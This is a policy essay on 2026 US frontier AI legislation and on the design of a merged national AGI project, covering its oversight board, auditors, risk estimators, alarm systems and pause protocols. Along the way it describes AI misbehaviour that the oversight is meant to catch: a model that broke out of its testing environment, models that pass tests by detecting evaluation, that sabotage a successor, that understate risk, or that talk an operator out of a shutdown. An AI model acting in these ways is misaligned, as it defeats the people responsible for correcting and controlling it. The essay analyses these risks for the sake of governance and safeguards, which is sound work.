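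In June Anthropic asked for governments to have the power to block dangerous deployments, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The company says the October draft would put those proposals into law. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic now worries more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether it can enforce them against everyone. The June shutdown and the supply-chain designation give that fear some basis. A sceptical court is good protection against officials who want to punish a company, but it is much too slow to deal with a model that has escaped.

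| | OpenAI's blueprint | FRONTIER Act (July version) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | CAISI, plus outside assessors it certifies | Evaluators with a Commerce licence | Evaluators who register with Commerce |
| Who can block a model | Nobody; the developer decides | The commerce secretary, with court review later | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
| Where findings go | The developer publishes them with its response | To Commerce in full and to the public with redactions | To Commerce within 72 hours, if the risk is imminent |
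| State laws on the same risks | Congress overrides them | Congress overrides them, but state attorneys general can sue under the act | Congress overrides them; Anthropic has promised to reword this part |

If officials do nothing, all three designs let the developer release the model. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the MONITOR Act, would reverse this by requiring approval before release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Licensing gives the best protection against a careless developer, but it also gives the most leverage to a president who wants a favour from a company, because officials can punish the company just by delaying approval.

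### What lobbying has changed

Congress had not passed any of these bills by early December 2026, but their contents have changed a good deal, most clearly on state law.

In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have restricted state AI laws for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, stops states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, with no end date. Senators also discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable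 steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The senators' draft would also have overridden state laws. By the end of September the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and allies including Public Citizen, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies asked Senate leaders to make federal law a minimum that states could exceed. They also asked for binding, government-set standards and mandatory independent audits. By 4 December, Hashim and colleagues reported, Congress had three serious proposals: the MONITOR Act, a revised FRONTIER Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block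 dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The advocates therefore got much of what they asked for, at least on paper. It is harder to say how much of this they caused. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters credited researchers and civil society with improving the first draft. Sponsors often thank their supporters, though, so this is weak evidence of influence. In the same statement, Representative Erin Houchin cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

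The evidence from the states is better. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier safety laws, and in its blueprint OpenAI urges Congress to build on them, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Lobbying the states also has limits. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and the two AI bills he signed this autumn still contain no "kill switch", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

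### Suing to stop development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

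Those warnings are awkward for the defendants, but a judge would still have to decide that building a model can be an unfair business practice, and then supervise a halt at five companies. Even if the plaintiffs won, the order might no longer apply after a government takeover, because California's business law would probably not bind a project that the federal government ran itself.

The case is too new to show whether this kind of suit can work. Lawsuits have been more successful at obtaining information. Anthropic's case led to the disclosure of the Pentagon memo justifying its designation, and the Protect Democracy Project reached an agreement over records of the testing framework, though officials later withheld key documents. A federal law could help or hurt such plaintiffs. The FRONTIER Act lets state attorneys general sue developers for penalties, but Hashim reports that Anthropic's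 draft would stop state courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds.

### Getting documents published

In early September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its secret framework for reviewing frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), officials had previewed the framework with selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The coalition argued that this entrenches the biggest labs, because everyone else has to prepare for a review without knowing the rules. That argument can persuade people who care about free markets but not about AI safety, which probably explains the coalition's breadth. More than a month later, the White House had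 still not published the framework.

The leak of Anthropic's draft had a faster effect. Politico published the text on a Friday, and by the following Tuesday the company had told lawmakers it would rewrite the wording on state law, which it admitted was "not precise enough". Anthropic depends on its reputation for safety, so criticism from safety advocates does it some harm. An administration that has chosen secrecy loses much less by ignoring a letter. Disclosure by officials probably requires a statute or a court order. The FRONTIER Act would require the secretary to publish final orders to block a model, with redactions, and to send Congress a copy of every order within three days.

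### Voters and election money

Political attention to AI has mostly followed events. Bullock dates the change in Washington to the Mythos announcement in April, and Hashim points to a summer of rogue AI incidents and warnings from company employees. Campaigners can have a bill ready for when such an event happens. The FRONTIER Act benefited from this kind of preparation, since its sponsors had circulated a draft weeks before the breakout that Houchin cited.

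Money may matter as much as attention. In February Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which backs candidates who favour AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Leading the Future, a rival group that supports lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million. The bills got stricter anyway, which suggests that money did not decide the outcome. But a safety movement that takes money from a lab is not fully outside the labs, and the October draft showed how far the movement and the lab can disagree.

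### Building capacity before imposing controls

*Radical Optionality* offers a strategy for people who do not know whether a government takeover is coming. Winter and Bullock would avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on the government's ability to regulate well later. They assume that AI as important as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do. They also assume that a technology with major military uses will inevitably attract government oversight, and that competent institutions take years to build. If they are right, a government that waits for certainty before building those institutions will have to improvise.

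Most of their proposals are about information and people. Developers would report sensitive matters to the government in confidence and publish the rest. An abandoned Biden-era rule of this kind would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Congress would pass a law making CAISI permanent, and outside experts would form a reserve that the government could call on in an emergency.

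They also want agencies to be able to update definitions. The bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. The FRONTIER Act partly repeats this mistake by letting officials raise its thresholds for computing power and spending but not lower them.

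The argument for spending so much is that the stakes are enormous, so a measure would be worth pursuing even if it had only a 5% chance of helping. This is a good argument for spending money, which the government has plenty of. It is weaker for political capital, which Winter and Bullock would also use freely. A senator who uses up favours on CAISI's budget may have none left for a limit on surveillance.

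Their strategy does not depend on whether consolidation happens. If Aschenbrenner is right that the government will rush into a giant project, it will run the project better with trained staff and good information. If he is wrong, a government with other good options is less likely to start one in a panic.

### Testing policies against scenarios

Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, checks whether a policy still looks good when the future turns out differently. He traces each proposal through four scenarios:

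- Plan A: the United States and China agree to slow down.
- Plan B: without a strong agreement, the US government builds a lead of at least a year and spends it on safety research.
- Plan C: companies lead the race, and those in front care somewhat about alignment.
- Plan D: companies race, and the leading one does not care.

Marsh thinks Plan A is by far the safest and the least likely. Many popular policies give mixed results. For example, a law letting the government pool the companies' computing power would strengthen the American position if talks with China failed, but it could make racing more tempting and alarm China, so Marsh is wary of it.

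He is comfortable with proposing a joint committee of Congress on AGI, which would last two years and have expert staff, access to confidential information and the power to subpoena laboratory leaders. Members of Congress hold many different values, and they turn over more gradually than the executive branch. The committee could therefore watch companies in Plans C and D and the president in Plan B. His other main choice is a register of advanced chips, mainly because it would help verify a deal with China. The post describes a government that barely understood AGI in 2025, a problem that the events of 2026 have partly fixed.

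The same test is useful for the power to block a model. In Plan D, that power might be the only thing that stops a reckless developer. In Plan B, the commerce secretary serves the president who ordered the race, so the secretary would be unlikely to use it against the government's own project but might well use it against a company that refused to join.

### Safety powers in a takeover

The main objection to pressing for public rules is that a government that wants to take control of AI could use powers that Congress granted for safety. If a developer refused to merge, for example, the secretary could use the FRONTIER Act to declare its next model an imminent danger and suspend it for up to 45 days before a court could look at the evidence. The threat of suspension might be enough to make the developer agree to the merger.

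Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers, such as an expanded Defense Production Act, out of their recommendations because a government could use them to concentrate power. They see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an example, since the Pentagon appeared to abuse powers that people might want it to have in a real emergency. Marsh concedes that hiring more AI experts into government could help the executive branch take over the industry. He considers this a minor risk because he thinks the country resists coups fairly well and much of the danger comes from laboratory leaders acting in secret. His view became harder to believe after officials took a finished product off the market.

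The reply is that a takeover without a prior law would have fewer limits. Officials needed no new safety statute to shut down Fable in June, and they never published their criteria. The FRONTIER Act would require written reasons and notice to Congress, and orders issued under it would expire. The Act would also be the only way for anyone in the government, "including the President", to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop a restriction imposed on those grounds in any other way.

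The reply is convincing for that danger. But the clause covers only actions that officials take because of catastrophic risk, and they could give another reason, such as distrust of a supplier. A safety law without such a clause would just add to the government's existing powers. Powers to gather information are safer to grant early, because an official who knows what a model can do still needs separate authority to seize or stop it.

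The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so much of the act might no longer apply to a merged project in which the government built the models itself.

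## The board, founding law and auditors of a merged national project

A merged national project would need its own founding law, because rules for private developers are unlikely to cover it. The most detailed published design for what that law could set up is *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse wrote on a research fellowship in September 2025. She assumes a single project under direct government control and takes no position on whether that is likely or a good idea.

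She held semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, in which the interviewer prepares questions but can depart from them. She does not say which expert made which recommendation, so the design is better treated as one well-advised person's proposal than as a consensus of the field. Much of it rests on precedents from other dangerous industries, especially nuclear power, and outsiders can check how those have worked.

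### Priorities and safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse announces four priorities for the project but sets out only three. First, its leaders should keep assessing how hard it is to align AI that is smarter than people, for example by tracking whether methods for correcting deceptive behaviour still work as models grow. Second, they should stay able to abandon a fast route to AGI if nobody can take it safely. Third, they should plan from the start for what comes after AGI, including how to use a decisive lead without using violence or taking away other countries' sovereignty. She concedes this last aim may be impossible.

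Seven safety features follow from these priorities:

1. Information escalation: technical staff must report dangerous capabilities to the project's leaders, and have protected ways to dissent.
2. Pause protocols: work stops at set levels of risk, and both junior staff and the president can stop a training run in an emergency.
3. Board oversight: an expert board with powers from Congress approves or blocks the most dangerous steps.
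4. Audit and risk monitoring: one team checks how the project manages risk, and another estimates how much risk there is.
5. A geopolitics division: a separate office follows rivals' progress and plans for crises.
6. A verification project: a national laboratory develops ways to check that countries are keeping to an agreement on AI.
7. A plan for automated research: the board limits how much authority the project gives to AI systems that do research, and how far they may speed it up.

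Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a project with these features would reach AGI later, because nobody yet knows how to show that a system much more capable than today's is safe. A government that merged the companies in order to go faster will be reluctant to accept this delay. The delay also makes the board the most important of the seven features, since the board could refuse permission to continue when everyone else wants to.

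### What the board would decide

Congress would give the board its authority by statute. Civilians would lead it because AGI has uses far beyond the military. Its members would be technical experts who can judge a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for its next step. These experts would have full votes, unlike the scientists on the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee, who only advised.

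The board's two main powers would be to decide whether the project may train a large model at a new level of computing power, and whether it may use a finished model internally for particular kinds of research. Small training runs, such as those for debugging, would need much less of its attention. The board could also order technical teams to report to it, and its members would have the same access as on-site contractors to data centres, documents and staff.

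A simple majority of the board would be enough for decisions the project can easily reverse, such as adopting a new way to test models. Decisions that may be impossible to undo, such as deploying a newly trained model or resuming training after a pause, would need a supermajority, because a board that wrongly refuses a model can approve it the following month but cannot bring back a model that has escaped.

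Hastings-Woodhouse worries that such a board could itself gather too much power, so she would confine it to technical safety as far as possible. The board could halt a model, but elected leaders and diplomats would decide what to tell China about the halt.

Her two main precedents are the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates reactors and nuclear materials.

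| | Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Proposed AGI board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The president nominates up to five members and the Senate confirms them; at most three from one party | Much the same, with five members | Modelled on the other two |
| Expertise | The law requires respected experts in nuclear safety | The law sets no particular level of qualification | Knowledge of catastrophic risks from AI |
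| Binding force | The Energy Department must answer its recommendations but can reject them | It makes binding rules and settles licensing disputes | The project needs its approval |

The proposed board would combine the defence board's expertise with the commission's power to make binding decisions. But the commission mostly regulates companies, from outside, and delegates much of the work to nearly 3,000 employees. The defence board is a closer match in one respect, because it oversees the government's own work, but Congress gave it only the power to advise. That precedent suggests it would be hard to persuade Congress to create a board that could overrule the government on its most prized project.

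A president might also try to avoid needing a founding law by using the Defense Production Act to bring about a de facto merger. A project created that way would have no statutory board. Congress would probably have its best chance to require one when it was first asked to fund the project.

### Auditors and risk estimators

A small board cannot follow the daily work of hundreds of researchers, so Hastings-Woodhouse adds two teams inside the project.

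The audit team would check whether staff follow the safety rules and whether the rules work. The second is much harder to check. A model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested, and the people who designed the test will be inclined to believe the result. The team could follow the example of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which tries to show how the company's own alignment methods could fail.

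Federal agencies already have more traditional auditors. Under a 1978 law, an agency's inspector general can see its records, subpoena information and hear from whistleblowers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2021 on the crash programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. An inspector general or the GAO could investigate an AGI project, but Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that either has the technical knowledge to test the project's safety methods. She therefore suggests a special inspector general for the project, like those for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank rescue.

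She presents the special inspector general as one way to fill the audit role, but there is a good case for having an in-house audit team as well. Researchers will show a half-finished experiment to a colleague whose job is to find its flaws, and may hide it from an investigator with subpoena power. But the project's leaders control the in-house team's budget and its members' careers, so the team is badly placed to investigate them. An inspector general who reports to Congress can tell it things that the leaders would rather keep quiet.

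At each major checkpoint, the risk monitoring team would estimate the probability of each bad outcome if the project went on to the next one, and add up the total risk of catastrophe. It would not judge anybody's work. Hastings-Woodhouse bases her case for a separate team on a 1983 report by the National Research Council, which dealt mainly with hazardous chemicals. Estimating a risk is a factual question, while deciding whether to accept it is a value judgement, and people who do both tend to let the judgement affect the estimate. The council did not recommend separate staff, because it feared that the two groups would stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse does recommend them, because the stakes are so high and because people who want to beat China will be tempted to conclude that the risk is small. She proposes weekly meetings to keep the teams talking.

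Nobody has a reliable method for making these estimates, and experts disagree enormously. Hastings-Woodhouse expects forecasts about the next step to be better than forecasts about the distant future, and hopes the team will improve with practice. An unreliable figure can still be useful if the same people produce it in the same way each time, because the board would learn something if it tripled. She also suggests that the team could use the project's own AI models as forecasters, with the board's approval. The team should at least not use the model under review, which might have an incentive to report a low number.

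### One decision, step by step

Suppose the project has trained a new model and its engineers want to use it to help design the next one. Hastings-Woodhouse does not specify the size of the board or the supermajority, so assume that the board has five members and approval takes four votes. The risk figures are also invented.

1. The technical team reports the model's test results to the board, to named officials in the executive branch, to the auditors and to the risk monitoring team.
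2. The technical team writes a safety case for this particular use, with a plan for what to do if something goes wrong.
3. The risk monitoring team makes its own estimate. It puts the chance that the model secretly sabotages its successor at 2%, but thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 0.2% to 10%.
4. The auditors check that the tests followed the rules and look for ways the model could have passed them dishonestly. A researcher who thinks the safety case is wrong can file a formal dissent, through a representative if the researcher wants to stay anonymous.
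5. The board votes. Three members accept the 2% estimate, and two vote no because of the 10%.

Three votes are too few, so the engineers cannot use the model to design its successor. The board could still approve a narrower use, such as letting the model write tests for the safety team. The engineers would need another vote to connect it to the internet later. Under the design, the president can order an immediate halt to a training run but cannot order a use that the board has refused.

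In this example, most of what the board reads comes from people who want it to say yes. The independent estimate and the audit are meant to give the two doubters something to rely on besides their own intuition.

### Who counts as an expert

The vote in the example depends heavily on who the five members are. AI lacks the broad agreement that nuclear safety has on what an expert knows, and different groups of AI experts give very different answers about the danger. Hastings-Woodhouse cites surveys in which researchers who publish on machine learning give lower estimates of risk than people who work on safety. In another survey of 111 AI experts, most had never heard of some basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and those who knew the ideas tended to worry more.

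She concludes that publishing many machine learning papers does not qualify someone to judge these risks, and would select members for their specific knowledge of loss of control and serious misuse. That is reasonable, since a member who has never thought about deceptive models cannot assess a safety case about one. But this criterion would probably also favor people who are more worried about AI. Learning about the risks may make people more concerned, or concerned people may be more likely to learn about them, and it is hard to tell which from a survey. A president who wants fast progress will say that the law has biased the board toward caution, and will have some evidence for it.

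The limit of three members from one party does little about this, because disagreements about AI risk don't closely follow party lines. Congress could reserve seats for experts in fields such as alignment research, computer security, weapons testing and the safety of other hazardous industries. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from defence testing bodies as well as AI safety organisations. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the president choose members of the defence nuclear board. A similar list for AI would at least make it obvious when a nominee was unqualified.

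She also names the Commerce Department's testing centre as an obvious source of members. That suggestion was easier to defend in 2025 than now, when the centre's officials reportedly answer informally to the White House.

### Firing the members who vote no

If the president in the example wants the model approved, the simplest way to change the result is to fire the two members who voted against it. The law has probably allowed this since 2026.

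On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court voted six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* to overrule a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect members of some commissions from dismissal without a good reason. The case concerned a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission whom Trump had fired because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the president must be able to remove, at will, officers who exercise the president's power. The majority reasoned that if one elected person controls the executive branch, voters know whom to blame when it goes wrong. The same argument applies to an AGI board, because voters could not remove five experts who halted the country's most important project.

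The dissenters feared the opposite problem. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that Congress had wanted some subjects, including nuclear energy, to "operate at a distance from partisan politics" (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*). A president may not have to fire anyone to influence an agency. Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor quoted in the same article, expects members of the federal energy commission to give in more easily to White House pressure now that they can lose their jobs.

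Something similar had already happened at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of Hastings-Woodhouse's two models. In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a member of the commission, the first such firing since it began work in 1975, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The email gave no reason. A White House spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction", according to Michigan Public's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). That is close to an argument against having a body whose job is to stop dangerous things.

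The Supreme Court left some exceptions open. On the same day, it protected a governor of the Federal Reserve, whose independence it traced to a "distinct historical tradition" going back to the early national banks. A new AI board would have no such history, and *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) calls the ruling narrow. The Court also noted that bodies with only investigative and informative powers may count as helping Congress rather than exercising executive power. An AGI board that only investigated and reported might fit that description, but one that could block a training run in a government project almost certainly would not.

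Even an advisory board needs a carefully drafted founding law. Trump fired two members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes but has no power to stop them. A district judge ruled the firings illegal because members whom the president can fire freely would be "beholden to the very authority" they oversee, according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. In July 2025 the D.C. Circuit let the firings stand during the appeal in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The statute had no clause on removal, and the judges declined to infer a protection. They were also not persuaded by the objection that the firings left the board with too few members to do its job.

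The more power Congress gives an AGI board, the less it can stop the president from firing the board's members. Hastings-Woodhouse proposed her board nine months before the Supreme Court's ruling, and the drafters of the founding law would now have to assume that a president can fire anyone on it.

### Counting votes by seats

The founding law can still make firing members much less useful. In the example, three of five members voted yes. If the law requires two-thirds of the members voting, the motion fails with 60%. But if the president then fires one of the two opponents, the same three supporters make up 75% of a board of four, and the motion passes. If the law instead requires four votes however many of the five seats are filled, three supporters are not enough even if the president fires both opponents. The president would need the Senate to confirm a replacement who would provide the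 fourth vote.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists supermajority rules among the tools that Congress appears to have kept, along with Senate confirmation, quorum requirements and general rules of procedure. According to the report, a supermajority on a balanced commission requires the consent of at least one member from the minority party. That works only if the minority's seats are filled. Trump had fired both Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, which is another reason to base the supermajority on the total number of seats instead of the number of sitting members.

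The analysts warn that such rules can stop an agency from acting quickly, or at all. For most agencies, that is a drawback. But an AGI project that needs its board's approval could not go ahead while the board was unable to act, which is the safer way to fail. The halt would also give the president a strong reason to nominate people the Senate will accept. However, months of deadlock could build support for abolishing the board, particularly if a rival country were catching up.

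### When seats stay empty

A president can also weaken a board by not filling its seats, as the vacancies at the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board show. The board has not had all five members since before the Covid-19 pandemic, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). Its chair retired in early 2025, leaving two members, one short of a quorum. Another member's term ended in October 2025, leaving only Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). In August 2026 she was still the only member and the board could not issue formal recommendations, according to nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), an appeal by campaigners who blame both parties for the vacancies.

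The board's staff have kept inspecting, and the departing chair gave senior officials the authority to demand reports from the Energy Department. But staff told GAO that without a full board the department might take their technical letters less seriously. The department has also limited what they can see. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) describes a letter in which the board's chair told Congress that it could not get unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous activities or operational databases. The law requires the department to give the board access, but that requirement was evidently not enough to secure it.

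This board had already lost its quorum when Hastings-Woodhouse called it an instructive model, and it never had the binding power she wants. Its decline is a reason to doubt the appointment process she would copy, but it also supports her case for a binding vote. The weapons sites can keep running while the safety board is short of members, so the government loses little by leaving seats empty or withholding documents. If a project needed the board's approval to proceed, members could vote no until they received any withheld documents.

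A smaller repair would let members stay until the Senate confirms their successors. A president could still fire members who stayed on, but would have to do so openly. Congress did roughly the opposite for the defence board in a 2020 defence law, which stops members in most cases from serving past the end of their terms, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*.

### If the president ignores a vote

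A president might leave the board alone and order the project to use the model anyway. Hastings-Woodhouse does not say what happens then, and this is the largest gap in the design. The board could object, but it would have no soldiers or engineers of its own. As with red lines, a court could help only if somebody with standing to sue knew about the order, which would probably be secret.

Congress could make it harder to defy the board by tying the project's money to the board's approval. Officials who paid for an unapproved training run would then be breaking spending law as well as the founding law, which would make some of them hesitate and give them a reason to ask for the order in writing. This would work better for training, which needs an enormous amount of electricity and computing, than for internal use, which can begin with a change to account settings.

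The law could also include an expiry date. Justice Neil Gorsuch observed in *Slaughter* that if Congress wanted to take back powers it had given to agencies, the president would probably veto the attempt, so Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both houses. If the project's authority instead lapsed every two years, a president who had ignored the board would need Congress to vote for a renewal. A president who had come to depend on the project would find it hard to risk losing that vote.

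### Separating safety from strategy

Even a president who respects the board may disagree with it about what counts as a safety question. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that no clear line separates safety questions from strategic ones. If the project uses a model to forecast what China will do, the board can check how often the model invents things. Whether officials should act on its forecasts, and how Chinese officials would react if they found out, are strategic questions, but the answers also affect whether this use of the model is safe.

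The case is harder when members know how close the rival is. Suppose the board has set its limit for this kind of risk at 1%, and the estimate for the new model is 2%. Members are then told in an intelligence briefing that China is two months behind. A member who thinks losing the race would be worse than a 2% risk may vote yes and call the model safe enough. The vote would be recorded as a technical finding, although the member had made a decision about national strategy.

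Keeping the briefing from the board would not solve this, since members read the newspapers. It would help to ask them separately whether the risk is below the limit and whether they would go ahead regardless, with only the first answer deciding the vote. If that answer was no and the president still wanted to use the model, the founding law could allow an override, provided that the president signed it personally and sent the reasons and the risk estimate to the leaders of both parties in Congress within a day or so.

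An override is weaker on paper than the binding veto Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, and a president in a hurry would use it. But a president who can fire the members already has much of that power, and can use it without giving reasons. An override clause would at least attach a name and a number to the decision. It might also give the president less reason to dismantle the board, though the defence board's history suggests caution, because its seats did not stay filled even when it could only give advice.

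## Raising an alarm and pausing work inside the project

The board can vote only on dangers it knows about. The first person to notice a danger would probably be a technician watching a training run, several layers of management below anyone who could cancel the run. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* therefore explains in some detail how a warning would reach the top and who could stop the work while others decide whether to believe it.

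### What triggers a report

Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical teams to report on their models at regular intervals (such as every quarter), each time effective compute grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list written in advance. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. If engineers learn to get the same result from half as many chips, effective compute per chip doubles.

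The reports have to start early because a model can do harm before anyone releases it. A spy could steal the weights of a model that only the project's staff use, or a model could escape during training. Developers also find unexpected abilities in their models.

The companies' safety frameworks, which set out what they will test for and how they will respond, suggest some starting values. In September 2025 Hastings-Woodhouse reported that OpenAI's framework called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold one. She found the frameworks vaguer about abilities. Anthropic had not yet said what would put a model at its fourth safety level, although it expected to get there within two years. xAI named the benchmarks it would use but not the scores that would make it act. Models have advanced a great deal since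 then and companies revise these documents, so her figures show how much the leading developers differed in 2025 but may not match their current rules.

If effective compute grows steadily tenfold a year, it doubles about every 3.6 months, quadruples about every seven and grows sixfold about every nine, so a quarterly report would arrive before any of the compute triggers was met. The compute triggers are useful when growth is sudden, for example when a new project pools several companies' chips for one very large training run. The list of abilities is the only trigger that depends on what the model can do, but it covers only abilities that somebody has thought of and knows how to test.

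President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, lacked such a list. It required companies to tell the government about plans to train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and to share their red-teaming results. But it did not specify which tests to run or which abilities to report, so a company could comply fully while revealing very little.

### Urgent warnings

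A quarterly report can go through ordinary channels, but for a danger that cannot wait, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, the system that US intelligence agencies use to send urgent warnings to the president. CRITIC was created after several embarrassing delays. According to the NSA's *Did Anyone Tell the President?*, an NSA alert took seven hours to leave the building during the Suez crisis of 1956, and a year later President Eisenhower heard about the launch of Sputnik 24 hours after it happened.

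CRITIC went into operation on 21 July 1958. According to Tidwell's *Notes on the Critic System*, an article the CIA has since declassified, critical messages had previously taken an average of nine and a half hours to get from the field to Washington. The average fell to about an hour and a half within months and to an hour or less by the end of the first year, against a goal of ten minutes. Much of the early gain came from agreeing beforehand which kinds of news were critical and putting a marker on those messages. NSA engineers later used a device that recognised the marker, opened the line all the way to Washington and kept other traffic off it until the message had passed.

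People in the field decided which messages to mark as critical, but officials in Washington evaluated them before telling the White House. Tidwell complained that some of these officials expected every message to be earth-shaking. Many messages reported a single sign of Soviet intentions that meant little alone, and only Washington had enough information to see a pattern.

In an AI project, one engineer might notice that a model had copied a file it did not need, and another that the same model had done unusually badly on a test. Neither would want to report it to the president. The project would have to tolerate many minor alarms, and somebody would have to consider all of them together. The team that estimates risk for the board seems best placed to do that.

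Hastings-Woodhouse would have the NSA run the new system, let contractors as well as officials send warnings, and hold regular drills like those of the State Department, which practises delivering these messages in under ten minutes. The NSA has the right experience, but it might also be one of the keenest users of the project's models. In the 1979 version of CRITIC, only the NSA could transmit a message to its destination. Sending each warning automatically to the board and the auditors would make it harder for anyone at the NSA to hold one back.

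### The gap between reporting and pausing

A pause threshold is a level of capability or risk at which work must stop until the project has met set conditions. The threshold for reporting an ability should be much lower, so that the board hears about a problem while it still has time to think. The gap between the two has to be larger than the biggest improvement anyone expects between tests. Suppose a test of help with biological weapons is scored out of 100, with a report due at 40 and a pause at 60. If each new model might score 25 points more than the last, one could score 39 and the next 64, and the board would get no warning before the pause threshold was crossed.

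Setting the upper threshold is difficult because many tests measure abilities far below the level that would cause a catastrophe. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to develop "limit evals", expensive tests of whether a model can do something truly disastrous, such as guide an amateur through the whole process of making and using a biological weapon. Until those exist, she would set the reporting thresholds very conservatively. She also thinks the project should pause if there is clear evidence that nobody can develop reliable tests in time. That follows from her premises, but it would be very hard to get a government to agree, because the project would have to stop without an alarming test result.

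Having no domestic competitors would make it easier for a merged project than for companies to keep to its thresholds. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was getting ahead. A single project could apply one set of thresholds to all frontier work in the country. But if the project was meant to beat China, its leaders could still justify lowering safeguards by pointing to a Chinese rival.

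### Stopping a training run

This example shows how an emergency pause might go. The incident and clock times are invented, but the events follow the order Hastings-Woodhouse proposes.

1. At 2:00 a.m. a junior engineer sees that a model in training has tried to connect to a computer outside its test environment. She calls the project's pause contact, the only other person whose help she needs.
2. At 2:05 the contact stops the run, without first deciding whether she is right.
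3. By 3:00 she has sent a written justification to the auditors and the risk monitoring team.
4. By about 7:00, if they think the threat is credible, the matter has reached the board and a senior official in the executive branch.
5. If nobody at a lower level has resolved the problem, only the board can extend the halt or let training resume. To resume, the technical team must present a safety case.

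The job of contact would rotate among the more senior staff. Whoever held it would stay away from the model while on duty, in case the model had become persuasive enough to talk them out of stopping it. The president would have to go through the same contact, because the data centre would have no connection to outside networks and so no remote off switch. Stopping the model could then depend on one person answering the phone, so the project would need at least one deputy.

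The design is weakest in the first hours of a pause. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a senior person's approval for any pause longer than an hour, which suggests that the run restarts if nobody approves. Once the matter reaches the board, resuming takes a supermajority, so the run stays off if members cannot agree. A manager who dislikes the interruption could therefore end it by withholding approval before any board member has heard of the problem. It would be safer to require a signature to restart the run at every stage.

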